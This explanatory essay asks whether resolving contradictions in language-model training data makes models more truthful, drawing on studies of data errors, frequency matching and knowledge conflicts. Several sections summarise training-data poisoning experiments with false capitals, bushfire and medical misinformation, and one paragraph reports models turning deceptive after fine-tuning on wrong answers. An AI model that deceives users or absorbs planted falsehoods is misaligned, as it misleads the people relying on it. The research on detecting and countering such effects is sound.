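# Does resolving contradictions in training data make language models more truthful?

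## What counts as a contradiction in training data, and what truthfulness means

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train one in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts each next token well in a very large body of text, the corpus. Fine-tuning continues the process on much smaller sets of examples that teach the model to answer questions, follow instructions or keep to a certain style. The Allen Institute for AI reports in *Olmo 3* (2025) that it pretrained an open model on a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages.

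Large training corpora contain conflicting claims, such as different birth years for the same person, different causes for the same war, or different chief executives for the same company. Resolving such contradictions means deleting or rewriting one or both sides before training so that the corpus no longer contains both. Some developers might instead leave them alone, on the ground that the model can learn something from the balance between the sides. A compromise is to keep both sides and label each with its source, date or reliability. People who favour resolving contradictions usually expect it to make the model more truthful. Whether they are right depends partly on how many of the conflicts in a corpus are actual contradictions.

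### Five things that look alike

Two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) gives a strict definition, under which no possible world makes both sentences true, but adopts a looser one for practical work, under which two sentences contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to both be true. Under the looser definition, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each might have sold the other a boat. Under both definitions, the sentences must be about the same thing. For example, a statement that Pluto's moon is 25 miles in diameter and a statement that Titan is 5,100 kilometres in diameter seem to conflict only if a reader mistakes one moon for the other.

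The simplest kind of contradiction comes from a factual error. In late 2024, Wikipedia's article on Oscar Niemeyer gave the age of another Brazilian architect, Lúcio Costa, as 29 in 1936. Costa's own article gave a birth date in February 1902, which would make him 34. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) lists this pair as a contradiction, and it is a true one because at least one of the articles must be wrong. Many human errors are similarly small and local. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classifies 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and attributes 200 to wrong words or numbers, including 57 wrong names, 29 wrong figures and 24 wrong dates. One correction changed "2 tons" to "20,000 tons". Such an error becomes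 a contradiction only when another text gives a conflicting value, so a search for contradictions would miss the wrong tonnage if no other text in the corpus reported it.

Statements about a fact that changed over time can differ without contradicting each other. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) uses the example of the chief executive of Amazon Web Services. Andy Jassy once held the post, and Matt Garman took it in June 2024. A page naming Jassy and a page naming Garman could each have been right when it was written, so with dates attached they don't contradict each other. Web text often leaves the dates off, and then the two statements look exactly like an error and its correction. Revised knowledge of a single past event is a harder case. De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictions from news, Wikipedia and similar sources, and concluded that they arise mainly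 because information about an event gets updated, as with a rising death toll, or because the parties see the event differently. The number of people an explosion killed on a given day doesn't change, so if an early count and a late count are each stated as the final toll, they contradict each other and at least one is wrong.

Expert disputes can be true contradictions even when nobody has made a careless mistake. The benchmark in *No More Free Lunch* (2026) includes two claims from medical abstracts about smoking and the same kidney cancer. One abstract describes a meta-analysis of 15 studies that indicates a protective effect, while the other treats an increased risk as established. Smoking cannot both lower and raise the risk in the same population. Researchers disagree about whether two texts contradict each other when they only report conflicting claims. "One team found a protective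 effect" and "another team found a harmful one" can both be true. De Marneffe and colleagues still mark such pairs as contradictions, because they want software to reveal the underlying disagreement. Semnani and colleagues treat them as false alarms. In their view, for example, "Alice believes Earth is flat" does not conflict with "Bob believes Earth is round". Under the definition above, such pairs are not contradictions either. This matters in practice because adding an attribution can turn a contradiction into two true statements.

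Statements about different people with the same name can appear to contradict each other. Liu and Roth give the example of George Washington, the first American president, and George Washington, a jazz trombonist born in 1907. The Wikipedia material contains a pair that is easier to confuse. One article gives 1805 as the birth year of Jonathan Browning, a gunsmith, and another gives 1859 for his son of the same name.

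The last group comes from rounding and differences of definition. Wikipedia's article on the New York subway gives the five-cent fare of 1904 as $2 in 2023 money, while its article on transit fares gives $1.70. If the first author rounded to the nearest dollar, both figures can be correct. A population of "5 million" is likewise consistent with "4.8 million" unless the text claims more precision. Two population figures may also differ because only one includes the suburbs, in which case both can be true. Semnani and colleagues count differing definitions of one term as a kind of inconsistency, so their totals probably include some pairs that a strict definition of contradiction would exclude.

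These apparent contradictions can far outnumber genuine ones. Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, worked with statements that software had extracted from 117 million web pages. They looked for relations that normally allow one answer, such as "was born in", and hand-checked 8,844 pairs of statements that gave different answers. Only 110 pairs, or 1.2%, were genuine contradictions. The other pairs included statements that Mozart was born in Salzburg and in Austria, that he died of renal failure and of kidney failure, and that John Smith was born in two different years, which referred to two different men. The extraction software is old, and current models handle synonyms and geography far better, but shared names still misled every system that Semnani and colleagues tested.

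*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sorts disagreements among search results into types, and *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) gives the counts for the dataset's 458 queries. Experts found conflicting opinions or research outcomes in 115 queries, outdated information in 62, and misinformation in 5. In another 115, the answers differed but were compatible. A set of real disagreements can therefore contain very few cases where one source is simply wrong. The counts don't show how often each type occurs on the web, because the queries came from collections that researchers had built around controversy, place and time.

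### How common contradictions are

The best estimate for a curated corpus comes from Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues drew 700 single facts at random from the English edition as of 1 November 2024. Their search system, which pairs a language model with human review, flagged 44 of the facts as possibly inconsistent with something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. People confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. The interval accounts only for sampling error. The researchers call the figure a lower bound because the system can also miss contradictions. Extrapolating the interval to the whole encyclopedia gives between 37.6 million and 121.9 million contradicted facts.

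The same team built a separate benchmark of 955 facts to study the kinds of inconsistency, and annotators judged 331 of the facts inconsistent. Numerical discrepancies made up 54.7% of those, and 42% of the numerical ones were off by a single unit, often a year in a historical article. Another 17.5% were logical contradictions, where one sentence negates the other directly or by implication. Differing definitions made up 10.6%, and conflicts over dates, durations or the order of events made up 7.9%. Wikipedia as a whole may have a somewhat different mix, because the team started from articles that Wikipedia's editors rank as especially important and filtered the candidates to raise the share of inconsistent facts. The large share of small numerical errors is encouraging for anyone hoping to resolve contradictions, because a birth year or an age usually has one right answer that a person can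 look up.

Rates also differ by subject. Semnani and colleagues report the highest rate for history (17.7%), followed by everyday life (16.9%) and society and social sciences (14.3%), with lower rates for technology (9.4%) and mathematics (5.6%). The appendix to their paper describes these as rates of "potentially inconsistent" claims. They cannot be rates of confirmed contradiction, because even the mathematics figure is well above the overall rate of 3.3%. The ranking of subjects is plausible, but the percentages are best ignored.

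None of this measures how often contradictions occur in the text that models mostly learn from. In the *Olmo 3* pretraining mix, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04% of the tokens, while pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supply 76.1%. The rate is probably higher in web text than in Wikipedia, whose editors try to make its articles agree, because no one does this for the web as a whole. The mix also draws on 104 Common Crawl snapshots, so it contains pages from many different years. Size matters too, because a fact counts as contradicted if any other passage in the corpus conflicts with it, and a larger corpus has more passages that might.

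Existing measurements of the web don't show how many facts are contradicted by other claims. Ritter and colleagues found that 1.2% of apparent conflicts were genuine, which is a share of conflicts rather than of facts. Liu and Roth cite a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google return conflicting evidence, but that rate is per question, and each question returns several pages.

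### Truthfulness, consistency and calibration

Truthfulness is how far a model's answers match the facts. It is separate from how well they match the training text and from consistency, which is how well they match each other. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses separate formulas for accuracy and consistency. When a model is asked the same question N times, accuracy is the share of answers that equal the correct one, while consistency depends only on how the answers are spread, regardless of which answer is correct. One measure of the spread is entropy, which is zero when all N answers agree and reaches its maximum, ln N, when all of them differ.

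Suppose someone asks a model five times how old Lúcio Costa was at the end of 1936, and it answers "29" each time. The entropy of its answers is zero, the best possible score for consistency, but its accuracy is also zero because he was 34. A second model that answers "34" three times and "29" twice is less consistent but more truthful. Similarly, deleting one side of every contradiction in the training data tends to make a model more consistent whichever side is deleted, but it makes the model more truthful only if the deleted side is usually the false one.

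A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, just as a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Such a model still gets about three in ten of those answers wrong, so calibration does not guarantee truthfulness. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the forecasting comparison and argues that pretraining by itself pushes a model towards calibration.

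The calibration they analyse compares the model's probabilities with the distribution of its training text. Their proofs assume that this text contains no errors, though they acknowledge that real corpora contain errors and that pretrained models may reproduce them. When the corpus contains falsehoods, a model can match it almost perfectly and still be badly calibrated about the world.

### Why training rewards matching frequencies

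Take ten documents that state the birth year of a minor painter in identical wording. Seven give 1902 and three give 1904. Treat each year as one token, and let p be the probability that the model assigns to 1902, which leaves 1 − p for 1904. Pretraining minimises a quantity called cross-entropy loss. For each document, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over the ten documents it adds up to:

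L(p) = −7 ln p − 3 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −7/p + 3/(1 − p). It is zero when 7(1 − p) = 3p, which gives p = 0.7. The slope is negative below 0.7 and positive above it, so the loss is lowest when the probabilities are 0.7 for 1902 and 0.3 for 1904, the same as the two years' shares of the documents.

The average loss per document at that point is about 0.61. An even split between the years gives 0.69, and a model that assigns 1902 a probability of 99% has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss on the three documents that say 1904 is so high. As p approaches 1, the loss grows without limit. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) derives the same result for any split between two options, and a lemma in *LLM Biases* (2026) extends it to any number of competing answers. Giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the text is called frequency matching.

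The derivation doesn't depend on which year is true. If the painter was really born in 1904, the same calculation puts 0.7 on the wrong year. The method of choosing an answer can then hide the disagreement. A system that always picks the most probable token will output 1902 every time and appear consistent. One that samples in proportion to the probabilities will output 1904 in about three replies out of ten, and will give the same year five times in a row only about 17% of the time.

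The result assumes that nothing else in the text distinguishes the two groups of documents. The lemma in *LLM Biases* applies to a fixed context, meaning the same preceding text. If all seven documents that say 1902 are encyclopedia entries and all three that say 1904 are forum posts, the contexts differ. The model can then cut its loss on the birth year almost to zero by predicting 1902 after encyclopedic prose and 1904 after forum posts. The counts no longer determine how it will answer a plain question, which resembles neither.

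Real models also only approximate these ideal probabilities. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows in a simplified model that a context with k equally likely next tokens takes about k times as much capacity to store as a context with one. This suggests that a two-sided contradiction takes more capacity to learn than an agreed fact, and that a language model may learn a probability some way from 0.7.

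Frequency matching is most useful as a baseline. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes training sets in which each problem appears twice, once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one. A model that only matched frequencies would score 0.5 when choosing between the two, so a reliably higher score means that something other than frequency leads the model to prefer the correct answer.

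## The case for removing contradictions

The first reason to resolve contradictions before training is that language models reproduce errors from their training text. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and consider it too obvious to need a formal proof. Because of frequency matching, a model that samples its answers will sometimes output the false side of a contradiction, even if most of the corpus is right.

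Long answers make this worse. Suppose a model writes a biography containing ten facts, and for each fact 90% of the relevant documents are right and 10% are wrong. If the model samples each fact independently in those proportions, the chance that the whole biography is correct is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

A larger corpus doesn't solve the problem if the falsehoods grow in proportion. If 70% of the documents about a painter give one birth year and 30% give another, a model trained on ten thousand of them can estimate that split more precisely than a model trained on ten, but it will still assign 30% probability to the less common year. The false share shrinks only if true documents multiply faster than false ones, and a wrong date that websites copy from each other can spread as fast as the right one.

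Disagreement among the false documents doesn't help a sampling model either. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* considers a case where half the text gives the correct answer and the other half is split evenly among N false ones. A frequency-matching model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each false answer 0.5/N, so the correct answer is the most probable whenever N is at least 2. But the false answers still add up to 0.5, so a model that samples will be wrong half the time.

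Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would produce some errors even on an error-free corpus, so removing contradictions can only prevent the errors that a model copies from its data. They also note that post-training, the training that follows pretraining, already reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But developers are unlikely to notice a wrong birth year for a minor painter, so the case for removal is probably strongest for obscure facts.

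### What deleting the minority version changes

If a developer deletes the three documents that give the painter's birth year as 1904 and keeps the seven that give 1902, the loss becomes −7 ln p, which is lowest when p is 1. The model's probability for 1902 therefore rises from 0.7 to nearly 1. A model that samples its answers will then almost never give 1904, while one that always outputs its most probable answer will give 1902, as it did before.

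Whether this makes the model more truthful depends on how often the majority is right. Take many facts that all split seven to three, where one of the two versions is true, and let q be the share of facts on which the majority version is the true one. Before the deletion, a sampling model is right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). Afterwards it is right with probability q. The gain is 0.3(2q − 1), which is positive whenever the majority is right more than half the time. If q is 0.4, accuracy falls from 46% to 40%. If q is 0.7, the results are:

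| | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model always gives its most probable answer | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy when the model samples | 58% | 70% |
| Probability the model gives the majority version | 70% | nearly 100% |

The developer could have reached the same 70% accuracy without changing the corpus, by having the model always give its most probable answer. Developers often want sampling for other reasons, such as variety, so deletion does help, but the gain is smaller than it first appears. Deletion also makes the model's calibration worse. The model used to assign 70% probability to answers that were right 70% of the time, and after the deletion it is almost certain of those answers even though they are right no more often.

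To change a model's most probable answer, a developer would have to delete or outnumber the majority version of a claim. Removal could improve truthfulness most when that version is false. The developer would then need evidence about which version is true, because choosing the more common one would keep the error.

### What exposure to false documents does

The experimental evidence comes from studies that add false text to training, mostly with small open models. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The new text covered 52 stable, well-established facts, and some of it was false, such as encyclopedia-style or forum-style passages in which hockey players hit a rubber ball instead of a puck. The researchers varied the share of false text and checked how often the models then gave the false answer.

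When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% and 100% they gave it more than 55% of the time, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract reports the 55% figure for all proportions from 50% upwards, which overstates the effect of an even split. At most proportions, another 25–35% of answers matched neither version. Among the remaining answers, the false version made up roughly 10% when 10% of the text was false and a little over 40% at the even split, close to what frequency matching predicts. The models had presumably seen the true versions many times in their original pretraining, so recent exposure seems to have had a large effect.

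The new training text contained only statements about these facts, so the exposure was much more concentrated than in ordinary pretraining. The 10% dose is the closest to a corpus where most documents are right. Removing the false text at that dose could have changed at most 5–9% of answers, and the models may have gotten some of those wrong anyway.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) come closer to a contradictory corpus, because their main experiments with two small Qwen models kept the true statements and added false ones. The corpus contained 465 true statements of each country's capital. For 11 countries, they added either 500 or 1,000 statements naming a wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Control models received the same number of extra statements, all true. With 500 false statements, which made up 52% of the statements about that capital,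 both models rated the wrong capital above the right one in 54.5% of direct tests. With 1,000, or 68%, they did so in every test. Across eight models from several developers, the rate with 1,000 false statements was between 95.8% and 100%.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether the false fact affects decisions that depend on it. In their game, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities. A fixed rule then uses the answers to pick one of eight cities. At the higher dose, models trained on the false fact ended the game on the false capital they had been taught more often than the controls did, but only by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Their accuracy in the game fell by more, between 3.3 and 26.4 points, partly because the rule can pick a third city when some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one.

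These results weaken the objection that a model can avoid the problem by giving its most probable answer. At the lower dose, the smallest model still ranked the right capital first in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games that switched from the right capital to the false one. In control models, the average preference for the right capital in these cases corresponded to odds of about 100 million to one per token. After false training, the odds were close to even.

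Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether developers can repair the damage later. In one experiment, they replaced all the true statements about the target capitals with false ones, then trained the model on the true statements afterwards. The model again preferred the right capital in 96.4–100% of direct tests, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A model that had received the same correction without the earlier false training scored 88.4%. In a second experiment, the original corpus had contained the true statements alongside the false ones. After correction, that model scored 98.8% on the direct tests and 82.7% in the game, and across three runs it scored sometimes above and sometimes below the controls.

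The second experiment is the relevant one for contradictions, and its result is much milder than the collapse in the first, where the corpus taught only the falsehood about those capitals. The second experiment still gives some support to cleaning early, because stopping the exposure was not enough for the model to recover. After further training on geography text that left out the target countries, the model's answers began with the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. The model recovered only when the later text included true statements.

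Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action, but only 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text. The false posts made up under 2% of the training text. After training on the false posts, the model produced 15 answers out of 36 that asserted arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after the neutral text.

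Rewriting the posts therefore removed most of the false story but did not fix the numbers. The model gave a wrong count of people charged in 18 of 36 answers after the corrected posts, 17 after the false ones and 2 after the neutral text. The corrected posts taught the model to mention charges but not how many people were charged. Correcting only the number did not remove the false story either. In a separate test, passages that gave the correct count of 24 but described arson arrests still led the model to assert such arrests in 58.3% of its answers.

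The smallest dose of false data comes from a medical experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, in which Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a training dataset with misinformation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. Babatunde Carew, in a summary for physicians, gives a P value of 0.038 for the comparison with unaltered models and notes that the study used only one training dataset. This is fairly weak statistical evidence for such a striking claim. The dose is also larger than it sounds, since 0.001% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would be about 59 million tokens. Cleaning the corpus is not the only defence, because Alber and colleagues also checked the model's answers against a database of medical relationships and caught 91.9% of the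 harmful ones.

False training text can affect more than factual answers. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on incorrect answers to mathematics problems, then tested the resulting models on unrelated questions. The share of misaligned answers, such as deceptive ones, rose from 4% when the training answers were mildly wrong to over 60% when they were most wrong, well above the share for models fine-tuned on correct answers.

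### The plan to rewrite the corpus with Grok

On 20 June 2025, Elon Musk proposed cleaning on a far larger scale. A new version of Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI, would first rewrite all human knowledge, filling gaps and deleting errors, and xAI would then retrain Grok on the result (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*). Musk's reason was that any model trained on uncorrected data contains "far too much garbage" (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). The announcement shows that the head of a major AI company accepts the argument for removal, but it includes no evidence that a rewritten corpus would make a model more truthful.

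Musk also asked users of X to submit "divisive facts" for the training, meaning statements that are politically incorrect but true. Particle.news' *Elon Musk Plans AI-Driven Rewrite of Human Knowledge* reports that critics, including the AI scholar Gary Marcus, compared the plan to George Orwell's *1984* and warned against rewriting history to fit personal views. The worry is about who decides what counts as an error. An editor can often check a birth year against a record, but people may disagree about what the evidence for a divisive claim shows or which evidence to trust. Whoever controls the rewriting then decides which side the next model learns.

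Using a language model to make the corrections doesn't avoid this. Grok was trained on uncorrected text. If its probabilities for the painter's birth year matched the frequencies in that text, and it always used the most probable answer, it would change 1904 to 1902 in the three minority documents whether or not 1902 was right. The new model would then be retrained on ten documents that all give 1902, with no sign that they had ever disagreed.

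### Falsehoods are not the same as contradictions

The main reply to the case for removal is that the experiments support removing falsehoods, not resolving every contradiction. Removing only contradictions would leave in any falsehood that no other document disputes. And when two documents do contradict each other, finding the conflict doesn't show which one to delete. The researchers didn't face that problem because they had invented the false capitals themselves and could check the bushfire posts against a police statement.

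Their controls also differ from what removal would produce. At the higher dose, the control models in the capitals experiment were trained on 1,465 true statements about each target capital. Deleting the false statements would have left only 465. The gap between the two groups therefore reflects the extra true statements as well as the absence of false ones. The neutral condition in the bushfire study is closer to deletion, but it concerns a single story.

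A direct test would take a corpus that contains both sides of many contradictions, clean it with a rule that has no access to the right answers, and compare a model trained on the cleaned corpus with one trained on the original. Such a rule could keep the wrong side of a contradiction. In the capitals corpus at the higher dose, a rule that kept the majority version would have deleted all 465 true statements about France's capital and kept the 1,000 that named Berlin.

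## The case for leaving contradictions in

A language model can answer from parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights, or from in-context knowledge, which comes from the prompt or earlier in the same document. Many products rely on in-context knowledge. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, software searches a collection of documents and puts the results into the prompt before the model answers. Those documents may contain news from after the model's training, but they may also contain mistakes. A model that always follows the prompt will repeat the mistakes, while the search is useless if the model always answers from its weights.

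The argument for leaving contradictions in the corpus is that a model can learn from them how far to trust what it reads. In a perfectly consistent corpus, copying a statement from earlier in a document would never lead to a wrong prediction, so training would give the model no reason to check that statement against its memory. The main evidence comes from *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026), which concludes that a model needs a moderate amount of inconsistency in its training text to strike a good balance between memory and context. An earlier version, *Training Dynamics of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge Utilization in Language Models* (2025), argued explicitly against treating inconsistency as an artifact to remove.

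### Invented biographies with occasional errors

Kim and colleagues trained a small eight-layer transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) on text about 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major. They generated five differently worded training paragraphs about each person and built documents that described each person twice. To create contradictions, they replaced each value in the first paragraph with a random alternative with a probability of 1%, 5% or 10%, and left the later paragraph unchanged. In one document, the first paragraph gives Annika Klara Wickizer's birthday as August 5, 1999, and the later one gives the original value, November 10, 2079.

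They then measured three things. To measure parametric knowledge, they had the model complete sentences about people from the training text, with no other information in the prompt. To measure in-context knowledge, they gave it a paragraph about a person who wasn't in the training text and had it complete sentences about that person. To measure preference under conflict, they gave it a paragraph with false details about a person from the training text and checked whether its answer matched the paragraph or the training text.

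When the training text repeated facts without errors, the model followed the prompt in the conflict test, even for people whose details it could recall almost perfectly. When 1% of the leading values were altered, it still followed the prompt early in training but switched to its memory as its recall improved. The switch badly hurt its accuracy on unfamiliar people. By the end of training, it answered questions about them correctly only 31.5% of the time, although the answers were in the prompt.

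An analysis of the model's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, suggests why. As training went on, attention moved from the values in the paragraph to the person's name, which the model uses to retrieve memorized facts. This happened even for unfamiliar people, about whom it had memorized nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model's ability to read values from the prompt decayed because training rarely required it any more.

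In the first experiments every person appeared equally often. Real text mentions a few people constantly and most people hardly ever, so the researchers also tried a skewed distribution, in which a person's frequency is inversely proportional to their rank. This preserved much more of the model's ability to use the prompt:

| Leading values altered | In-context accuracy, equal frequencies | In-context accuracy, skewed frequencies |
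|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

The likely reason is that the model never learned the facts about rare people well enough to answer without the paragraph. In conflict tests, it came to favor its memory over the prompt for the most common 5% of people, but kept following the prompt for the rarest 5%. With 1% of values altered, a fitted line shows the preference for memory rising by about 33 percentage points as the model's confidence in the remembered fact goes from zero to one. Without alterations, the rise is only about 2 points, so the skewed distribution alone did not produce the effect.

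The model's use of the prompt decayed when the skew was weaker. The model didn't learn to recall facts at all when the skew was much stronger, or when the number of people was raised to 100,000 and they all appeared equally often. Developers therefore can't assume that the amount of inconsistency on the web is a good amount.

### Why a 1% error rate is enough

Kim and colleagues explain the switch by saying that errors put a ceiling on how reliable copying can be. A short calculation makes this more precise. Let c be the probability that the leading paragraph gives the right value, and m the probability that the model's memory does. Suppose the two sources make errors independently, and that they disagree about a birth date. The odds that memory is right and the paragraph wrong, against the reverse, are:

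m(1 − c) : c(1 − m)

When the model's memory and a paragraph disagree, memory is more likely to be right if m, the probability that memory is correct, is greater than c, the probability that the paragraph is correct. In an error-free corpus c is 1, so the odds in favour of memory are zero however good the memory is. With 1% of values altered, c is 0.99. The model trained at that error rate gave the right value an average probability of 0.997 when it had no paragraph to read. If m is 0.997, the odds favour memory by about 3.4 to 1. For a person the model remembers with a probability of only 0.9, the odds favour the paragraph by 11 to 1.

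A model that minimises its training loss should therefore weigh its confidence against the usual reliability of the text, which is roughly what the experiment found. But it learns only an average reliability. Nothing in the altered paragraphs marked them as worse than the others, so the model could not learn which documents to distrust. (Learning to trust particular named sources is a separate matter.)

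### What real contradictions would teach

The altered values in this experiment differ from real contradictions in ways that favour the case for leaving contradictions in. At the 1% setting, only about 0.5% of the values in the corpus were false, because every later paragraph was correct. The errors were also random, so no single false value could become common. The model's memory was therefore almost always right, and learning to rely on it was a good policy.

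A model's memory can be wrong when a false claim is widely copied in its training data. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, models became more likely to give the false capital than the true one when false statements clearly outnumbered true ones. If such a model had also learned to rely on its memory over the prompt, it would be more likely to give the false capital even when the prompt included a correct atlas.

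The benefit Kim and colleagues found came from documents that contradict themselves, and it may not extend to documents that only contradict each other. Suppose that each of the ten documents about the minor painter gives a single birth year, either 1902 or 1904, throughout. Once the model has read the year near the start of a document, it can predict every later mention by copying it. Training on these documents therefore rewards following the context, just as training on error-free text does. Kim and colleagues did not test this kind of corpus, but by their explanation it should not teach a model to be sceptical of prompts. If so, a developer could resolve the contradictions between documents and lose little of the benefit.

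The conflict test also didn't measure truthfulness. Every paragraph in it was false, so a model that preferred its memory was automatically right. The test didn't check whether a model would accept a correct update to an old fact. A model that is very confident that Andy Jassy runs Amazon Web Services should still accept a recent article naming Matt Garman, but a rule based on confidence alone would push it to reject the article. When there was no paragraph to read, training on the inconsistent corpus gave the model no advantage. Its average probability for the right value was 0.997, against 0.998 after clean training.

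Even taken at face value, the result is an argument only against perfect cleaning. Altering one value in a hundred was enough to change the model's preference, and altering more made it worse at using the prompt. No practical cleaning method is likely to catch every error, so some inconsistency would probably remain.

### Models trained on ordinary web text

Kim and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with public copies saved at many points during training. They asked the models for the capitals of real countries, sometimes after a false statement such as "The capital of Argentina is Beijing", and of invented countries that appeared only in the prompt. When the prompt contradicted what the model had learned in training, the largest Pythia model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, at first tended to give the prompt's answer and later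 the learned one. It remained good at giving the invented capitals from the prompt. By the end of training, it gave the learned capital in 87% of conflicts and the false one in 5%. The pattern was weaker in OLMo-7B, where the figures were 55% and 39%.

This fits the theory but is much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. Nobody trained a second Pythia on the same text with the contradictions removed. Capitals are also among the facts that web text repeats most often, and a model might prefer such well-learned facts for other reasons.

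Kim and colleagues also put both models through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses. Pythia's preference for its memory fell from 87% to 18%, and OLMo's from 55% to 21%. A fairly ordinary later stage of training largely overrode whatever the models had learned from inconsistent web text about when to distrust a prompt.

In newer models, instruction tuning can have the opposite effect. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. When the prompt contained a short false sentence, such as one stating that Lionel Messi plays basketball, the base models followed it in 65–87% of cases and the tuned models in only 22–37%. But the tuned models' scepticism depended on the falsehood being badly supported. When the researchers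 expanded it into a short passage in which the NBA drafted Messi, the tuned models followed it in 88–99% of cases.

The content of the tuning data may explain why the effect can go either way. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that three common instruction datasets contain few examples whose answers depend on text the user supplies, and suggests that this teaches models to give such text less weight. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites a related finding by Goyal and colleagues that fine-tuning on questions a model can already answer strengthens its reliance on memory. A dataset full of questions about supplied passages would presumably weaken that reliance.

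Large commercial models often follow a single false sentence in the prompt. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed one before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These models presumably learned from a great deal of contradictory text, but it did not make them sceptical in this setting. They resisted more when they had already given their own answer, with Claude's rate falling to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. In that case they also resisted more for well-known subjects than for obscure ones, which resembles the pattern in the invented biographies.

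Following the prompt is sometimes right, since a user may want to know what a document contains. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence in only 6–71% of cases, depending on the model. A short instruction can therefore affect the answer more than anything the model inferred about reliability in pretraining.

### Teaching the same skill later

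If a model can learn when to trust a document after pretraining, developers don't need to keep contradictions in the corpus for that purpose. Kim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that it can. They took a model trained for up to 16,000 steps on error-free biographies and trained it for another 500 steps on biographies of 1,000 people that contained altered values. The model began to prefer its memory when it was confident, and this preference was stronger at higher error rates. Conversely, a model trained on the 1% corpus lost some of its preference for memory after brief training on clean text.

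The later training still used contradictions, but the researchers made them deliberately and knew which values were true. They could therefore choose how many to include and keep the errors out of everything else the model was learning. A developer could do the same with a small set of checked facts.

Other teams have taught the skill to larger models, with more varied examples. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) built a test with four versions of each question: alone, with misleading text, with correct text and with irrelevant text. They trained two small open models on pairs of good and bad answers, divided equally among the four versions. After training, misleading text turned 16.3% of Qwen3-4B's correct answers into wrong ones, down from 35.0%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rate fell from 31.5% to 20.6%. Neither model got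 worse on the other three versions.

The balance between the four conditions was important. When Sun and colleagues trained the Llama model only on misleading examples, it became slightly better at resisting them and much worse at using correct text. Something similar happened with the equal-frequency biographies, where a model that learned to rely on its memory stopped using the prompt properly. Training needs to include both reliable and unreliable documents.

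Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, used debates between models to generate training examples. For each question, they recorded whether the model's memory, the retrieved document or both supported the correct answer. They then trained the model towards that answer and away from wrong answers that had come up in the debate, which made it less likely to follow misleading documents. The researchers also noticed that this sort of fine-tuning can make models cut answers short, as in "Fort Dear", so they added a second training objective to prevent it.

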